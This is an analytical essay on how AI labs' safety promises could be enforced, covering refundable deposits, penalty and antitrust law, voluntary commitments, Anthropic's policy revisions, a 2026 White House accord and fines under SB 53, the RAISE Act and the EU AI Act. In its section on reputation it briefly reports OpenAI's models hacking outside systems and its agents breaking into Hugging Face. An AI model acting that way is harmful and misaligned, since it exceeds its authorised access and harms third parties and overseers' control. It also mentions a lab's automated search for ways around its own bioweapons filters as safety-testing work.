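The deterrence condition assumes that a lab's owners would bear the whole loss. Suppose a struggling lab has a deposit of $1.7 billion, but its shares would be worth only $600 million if it kept its promise and got the deposit back. Breaking the promise would gain it $850 million. If it breaks the promise and still gets the deposit back, its shares are worth $1.45 billion. If it forfeits the deposit, it is insolvent, so its shareholders have nothing and its creditors bear the rest of the loss. With *p* = 0.5, breaking the promise is worth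 an average of $725 million to the shareholders, more than the $600 million from keeping it.

A larger deposit would not change this, because the shareholders already stand to lose everything. The chance of a forfeit would have to rise to about 59%. The agreement could also require members to report their finances and to stop releasing models if their net worth fell below a set level, though a lab in financial trouble would have the most reason to hide it.

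Mining shows how hard it is to keep such guarantees large enough. Before a company mines on US federal land, it has to provide a financial guarantee that covers the cost of restoring the site. In *Hardrock Mining* (2008), the US Government Accountability Office looked at 1,463 operations with guarantees worth about $982 million. At 52 of them, the guarantees fell short by a total of about $61 million. The land agency had reported a gap of $28 million because it let surpluses at some sites offset shortfalls at others. The labs could make the same mistake if they judged an agreement by the total in the fund, since one lab's oversized deposit doesn't deter another lab from breaking the agreement.

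Some coal states went further and accepted *self-bonds*, which are promises to pay backed by a company's own finances instead of collateral. Alpha Natural Resources had about $411 million in self-bonds in Wyoming when it filed for bankruptcy in August 2015, and the state agreed to a priority claim of up to $61 million. If a lab pledged its own finances instead of a deposit, its rivals would also risk not being paid in full.

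The deposit needed to deter a lab depends on what the lab would gain from a breach, which outsiders can hardly observe. Mining regulators, by contrast, can roughly estimate the cost of filling and replanting a pit. The amount that deters a lab is also unrelated to the damage a breach might cause. A forfeit of $1.7 billion could outweigh the benefit of a head start and still cover only a small part of the harm from a dangerous model.

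### What happens when people play the game

Economists have tested refundable deposits in laboratory experiments with human players. *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) uses a design in which players decide whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit before they choose how much to contribute to a shared good. If enough of them join, the agreement takes effect, and members who contribute as promised get their deposits back.

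*Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017) found in a later experiment that deposits could increase contributions even when players were uncertain how much the shared good would benefit them. Deposits helped even when they were too small to make breaking the promise unprofitable. Cherry and McEvoy think that paying in advance helped the players coordinate. If that holds for labs, a deposit well below *g*/*p* could still be useful among labs that would keep their promises if they expected the others to, but it would not restrain a lab that meant to cheat all along.

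Getting players to join is at least as important as punishing those who cheat. McEvoy (2008) found that contributions fell when coalition members could break their commitments and had to pay for enforcement themselves. Cheating was common, and a coalition needed more members before joining was worthwhile. Contributions rose significantly when the coalition could form only if everyone joined. In *When Does Informal Enforcement Work?*, players could free-ride by staying out or by joining and breaking the rules. The results suggest that enforcing the rules improves compliance only if something also enforces participation. Both findings support the three-lab scheme's rule that one missing deposit cancels the agreement, even though the rule gives the least willing lab a veto.

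These players risked small sums for about an hour, and no company depended on the outcome. Lipman et al. (2022) note that many people say in surveys that they would put down money to back a personal goal, but far fewer do so when the money is their own. Firms may behave differently, but a chief executive who supports deposits in principle is weak evidence that the board will approve one of $1.7 billion.

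### When a fine becomes a price

A penalty can also make a breach more acceptable. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of them began to charge parents 10 shekels, about $3 at the time, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents at those centres roughly doubled. The centres dropped the fine in week 17, but lateness stayed at the higher level. A common interpretation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping staff waiting before the fine, but then saw it as the price of extra care.

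The study has limits as a guide to large deposits. It covered ten centres in one city, and the fine was tiny compared with the monthly fee of about 1,400 shekels. Gneezy and Rustichini didn't observe what the parents were thinking, and they offered another explanation themselves, that parents learned from the small fine that the centre would do nothing worse. Across the 50 experiments surveyed in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012), payments and penalties often weakened people's moral motives but sometimes strengthened them.

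Small deposits helped in Cherry and McEvoy's experiment, but the small fine in Haifa did harm. One plausible reason is that the players chose together to pay a deposit in support of a shared promise, whereas the day-care centres imposed the fine on parents who had promised nothing new. When a lab signs, its deposit looks more like the players' deposits. But once a release is worth more than *pD*, the lab's finance department may start to treat the deposit as the price of a permit.

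The agreement can make that harder by stating that a lab must still meet its obligation after forfeiting its deposit. A lab that releases an untested model would lose its deposit and still have to test the model and publish the result by a new deadline, backed by a new deposit. If it missed that deadline too, it would forfeit the new deposit, so a single payment could not buy a permanent exemption.

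## Would contract and competition law allow labs to owe each other forfeits?

A lab that has forfeited $1.7 billion will probably sue to get it back. Even if a smart contract has already paid out the money, a court can order the recipient to return it. The lab's two main arguments would be that the forfeit is a penalty, which courts do not enforce, and that the whole agreement illegally restrains competition.

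### The rule against penalties

Contracts often set in advance what a party will owe for a breach, such as $5,000 for each day a builder finishes a house late. US courts enforce these sums, called *liquidated damages*, only if they are reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US law, the difficulty of proving the loss also matters. If the sum is unreasonably large, the injured party can claim only the loss it can prove. The Restatement's test also covers money already handed over, so paying in advance does not avoid it.

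The deterrence condition instead bases the deposit on the cheater's gain divided by the chance of a forfeit. One deposit can still satisfy both approaches. In the two-lab example, a lab saves 3 units by withholding its report, and its rival loses 5 by not getting it. If every breach leads to a forfeit, a deposit of 4 is enough to deter and is still less than the rival's loss. But if only half of all breaches led to a forfeit, the deposit would have to be at least 6, which is more than the rival loses. With these numbers, a purely compensatory forfeit deters only if the chance of a forfeit is at least 3/5.

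The same happens with the larger figures. Suppose a head start brings a lab $850 million, all of it taken from its rivals. A deposit of $1.7 billion is then twice the rivals' loss, and the second half is needed only because some breaches go undetected. A US court could well call that half a penalty. If better audits raised the chance of a forfeit to 90%, the deposit would fall to $944 million, about 11% above the loss. That would be much easier to defend as an estimate of the loss, and so easier to enforce.

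California law is somewhat more favorable to labs that want to keep a forfeited deposit. In contracts between businesses, courts presume that the forfeit clause is valid unless the party challenging it shows that it was unreasonable when the parties signed. The sum must still be reasonably related to the harm they could have expected from a breach.

Sending forfeits to a charity, which looked like the best protection against collusion, makes the US test harder to pass. The charity loses nothing when lab C hides a report, so labs A and B would have to argue that the payment represents their own losses, even though they receive none of it.

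In *Lake River v. Carborundum* (1985), Judge Richard Posner argued for enforcing penalty clauses because a company's willingness to accept a penalty makes its promise more credible. He also doubted that sophisticated companies needed protection from such clauses. The same reasoning supports penalty deposits. Posner still struck down the clause in that case because Illinois law required him to.

English law has moved closer to Posner's view. For most of the twentieth century, its courts asked whether a sum was a genuine estimate of the loss. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court asked instead whether the sum was "out of all proportion" to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept. The seller of an advertising business had competed with it after promising not to, and the court let the buyer withhold the remaining instalments of the price. In a companion case, the court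 upheld an £85 charge against a driver who had overstayed in a free car park. The operator had lost nothing, but it had a legitimate interest in freeing up spaces.

Labs could use similar reasoning. A and B publish costly information only because C has promised to do the same, so they have an interest in making that promise credible. They can also explain why imperfect detection calls for a larger deposit. A wish to punish the offender, however, is not a legitimate interest. English courts start from a strong presumption in favour of terms that well-advised parties of similar bargaining power have negotiated. They might enforce a forfeit of $1.7 billion, but probably not one of $102 billion for a single missing report.

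American labs could choose English law and arbitration in London. US courts usually respect such choices, though they can refuse if the result would violate a fundamental public policy. US competition law would still apply to the labs whatever law they chose.

### Calling the forfeit something else

Creditors tried to avoid this problem centuries ago with the *penal bond*. An English borrower who owed £100 would sign a bond for £200, which became void if he repaid the £100 on time. A timed commitment has the same structure, since the lab owes the deposit unless it opens its report by Friday. Judges began to limit creditors to their actual losses, and Parliament confirmed the change around 1700. Under the Restatement, a bond is likewise unenforceable to the extent that it exceeds the loss. Calling the deposit a bond would therefore do little to help one private company enforce it against another.

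The labs could present the deposit as a conditional refund instead. Each would pay 200 units to join and receive a "reward" of 200 for publishing on time. Courts tend to judge such terms by their effect rather than their wording. In *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998), a lender charged borrowers for repaying a loan early but waived the charge if they had never been late. The California Supreme Court treated the charge as a penalty for late payment. In *Workers Trust v Dojap* (1993), an appeal from Jamaica, the Privy Council in London made a seller of land return a 25% deposit, less any loss the seller could prove, because the customary deposit was 10%.

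A contract that gives labs a real choice between publishing and paying is more likely to be enforced. After *Makdessi*, the English rule against penalties applies only to sums that become due because of a breach, and a lab that pays for permission to stay silent has not breached anything. US courts also enforce genuine alternatives. Although this version is the safest in court, it is the weakest safety commitment, because it would turn the forfeit into a price, as happened with late-pickup fines at the Haifa day-care centres. The labs would also have to give up the rule that a lab must still publish after losing its deposit.

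### A signed cheque in place of locked money

Cryptographers had considered relying on the courts before Bitcoin existed. Yehuda Lindell's *Legally-Enforceable Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (2008) describes a protocol for two parties. If one party learns the output and the other does not, the other holds a digitally signed cheque from the cheater, which a bank or court can honour.

Suppose labs A and B compare their scores and agree on a penalty of 100 units. If B reads the answer and cuts the connection before A gets it, A still has B's cheque for 100. Cleve's theorem still holds, because Lindell's protocol does not force B to deliver the result. Like a penalty deposit, the protocol makes quitting expensive, but it doesn't tie up any money beforehand. At 8% a year, a lab that didn't have to deposit $1.7 billion would save $136 million annually.

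The saving comes with a credit risk, because B's cheque may be worthless if B is insolvent. If A has to sue, B can raise objections to the underlying deal and keeps the money while the court decides. With a locked deposit, A receives the money and B has to go to court to recover it.

Lindell's cheque also proves only what B signed. It does not make an excessive sum reasonable, and a court will generally not order a company to keep a promise that competition law forbids.

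### Why a safety agreement can look like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. A few kinds, including price fixing and usually agreements to limit output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts do not consider the justification.

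Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is an agreement between competitors to halt both development and releases. If a court treated that agreement as an output restriction, the labs would lose without the court considering their safety arguments.

Adding forfeits makes the labs' agreement look more like a cartel. Members of a cartel face the same dilemma as the two labs, because each does better by secretly selling more while the others hold back. Cartels therefore last longer if they can detect and punish cheating. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had organized a boycott of shops that sold copies of their designs. Their guild sent inspectors into shops, held hearings and fined members who broke the rules. The Supreme Court condemned the scheme and objected to this private system of trial and punishment,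 even though the designers said they were only fighting piracy.

Felstead notes that commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection could make a pause work, but they would also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Plaintiffs in antitrust cases often struggle to show that competitors agreed on anything, but labs that used a smart contract would have recorded their agreement on a public ledger.

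The penalty rule makes this worse. To show that a forfeit of $850 million is reasonable, A might tell a court that C's early model release cost A $850 million in sales. A cartel member would describe its losses from a defector in the same way.

### Why testing and publishing are easier to defend

A duty to test and publish the results does not by itself reduce output, because each lab remains free to decide which products to release. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court condemned dentists who had agreed to withhold X-rays from insurers, whereas labs that agreed to publish test results would be giving customers more information.

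In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Labs that agree to delay a release therefore cannot count on the defence that competition itself is too dangerous. Labs that agree to publish reports can argue that the reports help customers compare models, which benefits competition. Felstead allows that a court might treat frontier AI more leniently, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to advise it about years of litigation and triple damages.

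The three-lab scheme also carries some legal risk, because it requires publication before release and freezes each model for about eight weeks, which a plaintiff could describe as an agreed delay. Each lab could instead choose its own test date and release its model as soon as its report is public. The labs would then no longer publish simultaneously, so one would again go first, but its rivals would already have money at stake.

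Labs would also have to keep private what the public does not need. If they exchanged unreleased scores, they could use them to coordinate launches. Sealing the reports until everyone can read them reduces that risk. The rule that returns a lab's deposit even when its model fails the test also helps, because a contract that made a lab forfeit money for releasing a failed model would limit output directly.

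Forfeits paid to rival labs are easier to justify as compensation under the penalty rule than forfeits paid to a charity, but they also look more like transfers inside a cartel.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California over an alleged arrangement much looser than a deposit contract. The case is *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC* (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The plaintiffs allege one violation of Section 1 and seek triple damages and an injunction on behalf of a proposed class of subscribers.

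The plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement comes largely from 12 September, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Musk endorsed it an hour later, OpenAI's Sam Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis at 7 p.m. (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the endorsements as acceptance. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they rely on no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

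The plaintiffs also had to explain how subscribers lost money when prices had not risen. Their answer, which Levine describes as a "quality-adjusted overcharge," is that customers pay the same monthly fee for models that improve more slowly than competition would have required. They concede that the effect has not yet reached shipped products, because the alleged agreement dates only from September, but they say the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and to release models.

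That seems a weak point in the case, as does the vagueness of the alleged deal. Agreeing that progress should be slower does not settle how much slower, for how long, or what happens to a lab that speeds up. A deposit contract would specify all three. The plaintiffs do cite more than public posts, including a working group that they say company representatives had attended regularly since July.

According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency to regulate AI. That concession is sensible because US law generally protects competitors who lobby the government together.

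By 3 October, the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had responded and the court had not certified a class. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the other companies' responses on 15 October. The court set the first case conference for 23 December.

### The request for a waiver

Amodei anticipated the legal problem in his essay. He wrote that the government should mediate talks between labs, or at least enable them, and would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin.

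Stan reports that the plaintiffs in the lawsuit present the companies' request for a waiver as proof that they knew they were coordinating, and their decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. This puts cautious companies in a difficult position, since asking whether a plan is legal can be used against them. But the request is weak evidence of guilt, because a company with a lawful plan and careful lawyers would ask the same question.

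The Trump administration has shown little enthusiasm for a waiver. On 15 September, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). A later Law360 article, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, attributes a harsher term to the administration, which implies that the companies are trying to keep out competitors. The article describes the request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei's essay asked for a narrow waiver for conversations.

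Not all officials have ruled out cooperation. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a top US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. In April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, had said he wanted America to be a "giant" in AI without companies breaking the rules on sharing information and collaborating (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

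Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts in November whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI capabilities needed special protection, and published their replies in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance to avoid a slippery slope.

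One respondent criticized the idea that existing law can simply weigh safety against lost competition, arguing that *Professional Engineers* arguably rules out such balancing and that agencies lack the expertise for it. If agencies could excuse a restraint for the sake of safety, companies could ask them to excuse others for different social goals. The respondent preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily.

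### What the labs could still do

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over an antitrust waiver suggests. Felstead (2026) maintains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that policymakers already have the tools to protect this work. Deposits are harder to fit within competition law than joint research because they add penalties to the collaboration.

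The labs could first describe their contract to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review letter*, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. They could also ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. In 2014, the department used a business review letter to clear a platform run by the company CyberPoint for sharing information about cyber threats. A contract to publish test results has a fair chance of similar treatment, but a contract to delay releases has a much smaller chance. A favourable letter would not stop state attorneys general or subscribers from suing. Broader guidance might influence courts, and Felstead reports that the two agencies have opened a joint inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors.

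A standards body could write the test plan and reporting rules. One of the Chamber's experts thought such a body might work within current law, and Hassabis had already proposed one for the industry. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, joint research ventures that notify the government face actual rather than triple damages, and courts must judge them by the rule of reason. Joint testing might qualify, but the act does not cover agreements that restrict how members market their products. The body would also need members from outside the leading labs, because those labs could otherwise write a standard that only they can afford to meet.

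Each lab could instead sign a separate contract with a neutral organization and owe any forfeit to it. Felstead thinks a similar design for coordinated pausing, in which each lab contracts with a common auditor, is more defensible than a direct agreement between labs. But he warns that it still works like a joint restraint if one lab's failed test stops another lab's release. Courts have also found conspiracies in sets of separate contracts when each company signed on the understanding that its rivals would too.

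To avoid that, each deposit would have to be independent of the others. A would owe its report whether or not B and C had signed, and B's bad result would not affect A. The labs would then have to abandon the rule that refunds everyone if one deposit is missing, which made it safe to join. A lab might still sign alone to win customers' trust, but a lab that needs assurance about its rivals would get much less. The neutral organization would also have difficulty with the US penalty rule, since it would have to show what a missing report cost it. In England, it could rely on its interest in keeping the testing scheme credible, much as the car park operator relied on its interest in freeing up spaces.

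Legislation would solve more of these problems than any private contract. Felstead calls it the cleanest solution, because labs that obey a binding law are not conspiring with one another, but considers action by Congress the least likely solution in the near term. In June, Amodei asked for mandatory testing for risks from cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Congress could require labs to post deposits with the government as well as run the tests. The penalty rule would then be less of an obstacle. In *Clark v. Barnard* (1883), the Supreme Court let Rhode Island keep a railroad company's entire $100,000 bond without proving any loss, after the company failed to finish its line on time.

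## What do reputation and public law enforce now?

No law yet requires an AI lab to post a bond like the railroad's. A lab that breaks a safety promise today risks damage to its reputation and, in some places, a fine. Labs began making public safety promises in 2023, before the laws that impose these fines, so there is some evidence of how well reputation makes labs keep them.

### Eight promises to the White House

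In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased model weights from theft and report publicly on safety. The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House set up no system to monitor compliance.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on whether they had publicly documented keeping their promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator.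 They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

The companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of them scored zero. (The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but that cannot be right if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. The other five could then bring the average to 20.8% at most.)

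The scores measure what companies disclose, so a company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and describing security in detail may weaken it. The scores are still a fair test of reputation, because customers and job candidates can reward only the practices they know about.

All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated images and audio, is misleading because companies that made no such models passed automatically.

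Vague promises were another problem. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some child abuse from being detected. Two researchers with a detailed rubric disagreed on a quarter of the scores, so customers are unlikely to agree on who broke a promise.

### Nine versions of one policy

A lab can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has replaced it eight times since. The company logs and explains the changes, which makes it easier to criticize than labs that explain less.

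The first version of Anthropic's RSP committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It allowed exceptions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the second version widened this exception by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same capability threshold without equivalent protection. Many people still thought the promise to pause was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

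When Anthropic published the second version of its policy in October 2024, it disclosed four ways it had fallen short of the first. In one case, it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Anthropic (2026) explains that the delay improved the tests, and that the new policy extends the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Under a deposit contract, Anthropic would have lost its deposit on the first day of the delay. That would have been harsh for a delay that, in Anthropic's view, posed minimal risk, but a lab that judges its own delays can always decide that the deadline was unreasonable.

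A change in May 2025 was harder for outsiders to assess. Anthropic's policy had required its next level of security to stop most thieves inside the company. Anthropic dropped that requirement for all "sophisticated insiders", then put the level into effect for the first time later that month. Anthropic argued in its changelog that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the model's safeguards, so the few employees capable of stealing the weights hardly affected the risk. The argument is plausible, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic had corrected a mistake or relaxed a standard it was about to miss.

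The February 2026 rewrite removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons besides the collective action problem. First, its tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Longer studies took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. Second, the US government had shifted its attention to competitiveness. Third, a single company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards required at higher levels. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined those levels so that they were easy to meet, but this would have defeated their purpose.

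Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a commitment Anthropic would not keep. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they were right, breaking the promise would never have damaged Anthropic's reputation enough to make the promise credible.

In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished one of these goals on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters. Anthropic itself set the goal, made the comparison that showed it had been met, and announced the result. The policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has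 redacted important information.

Later versions tightened some parts of the policy and loosened others. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that since July, the company has had to share the full risk reports with only 200 employees instead of everyone with regular clearance.

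Other labs have given themselves similar flexibility. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided it publicly discloses the change.

On 30 November 2026, nine months after it dropped the commitment to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is evidence against the most cynical reading of the February rewrite. But Anthropic chose when to start the pause and can end it at any time, so its rivals cannot rely on it as they could on a binding promise.

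### Do recruits and customers reward good practice?

Amodei thinks most people underestimate the force of reputation because it works in a decentralized way. He believes that customers and the media, as well as the job candidates he has described, sometimes push other labs to copy a good practice. Some evidence supports this view. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first policy, and eleven companies have now followed it. Anthropic also committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and the White House accord signed later that month called for outside evaluators at all six companies.

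Copying can also weaken commitments. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Amodei concedes that a lab has more influence when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A lab that wants to set an example therefore has a reason to race.

Reputation also depends on how a lab compares with its rivals. A researcher who wants to work on the most capable models has only a few labs to choose from, so a lab can recruit them by being somewhat more careful than the others. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be "the best given the alternatives" and still fall short of what the situation requires.

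Outsiders often learn about bad practice too late to act on it. In September 2026, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. People who joined OpenAI or bought its products in those months could not have taken the warnings into account.

Investors could impose the largest penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If a broken promise reduced that valuation by 1%, OpenAI's owners would lose about $14 billion, far more than the $1.7 billion deposit in the worked example. But OpenAI was seeking this money only two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident may have lowered the valuation, but it didn't scare investors away. Investors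 may also value a lab more if breaking a promise gives it a lead.

### A "morally binding" accord

The accord that six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term President Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

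1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any way to enforce the accord. Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start, and its text leaves room for later laws.

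The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on the following dates, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| Deadline | What each company will do | Could a program check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team | Only that the company named one |
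| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, from a contract signed by the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timeline for technical controls | Yes, though not whether the timeline is adequate |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place | Only that a document exists |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | Yes, from signed minutes |

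Dates make it much easier to see whether a company has complied, and a deposit could back most of these steps. But a company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December and giving it little to do, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet, so a company that tried and failed would not have broken its commitment.

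The accord might have some indirect legal force. US law prohibits deceptive business practices, and the FTC can act against a company that publicly promises one thing and does another. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier FTC order about its privacy promises. But a first broken promise usually leads to an order rather than a fine, and it is hard to prove that a company broke an accord this vague. Duball observes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is still a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the deadlines.

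### What three laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

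This comes close to the promise in the two-lab example. It also makes some voluntary promises enforceable, because a lab that ignores its own framework breaks the law. But each lab chooses its own tests and thresholds, so a lab that promises less has less to comply with. Like many companies, Anthropic separates its legal duties from its voluntary goals. It covers the legal duties in a Frontier Compliance Framework, so the more ambitious promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy remain largely voluntary.

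New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. The legislature first passed a stronger bill, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations.

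The EU AI Act goes further on testing. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by simulating attacks, and must reduce any systemic risks they find. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Most of the resulting information goes to the European Commission's AI Office rather than the public. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

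| Law | Start of enforcement | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | January 2026 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | January 2027 | New York's attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | August 2026 for general-purpose models | The European Commission | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher |

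There has been little enforcement so far. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex had violated SB 53. OpenAI denied this. No regulator seems to have announced a fine under any of the three laws.

### The fines and the gains

In the worked example, a lab gained $850 million from breaking a promise. The maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million. Even if regulators caught every violation and imposed the maximum fine, a lab would have to violate SB 53 850 times, or the RAISE Act 284 times, before the fines matched the gain.

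The European fine could be much larger. If it were based on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of $68 billion a year, the maximum would be about $2 billion, which would deter the breach if the chance of paying it were at least 42%. But the law uses the previous year's revenue, and Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only $1.4 billion, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing. If every quarter of 2025 had matched that, a fine imposed in 2026 could not exceed $168 million, about a fifth of the gain. A fine based on past revenue is weakest against a lab that is growing quickly, which may also be the lab with the most to gain from a head start. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be around $12 billion.

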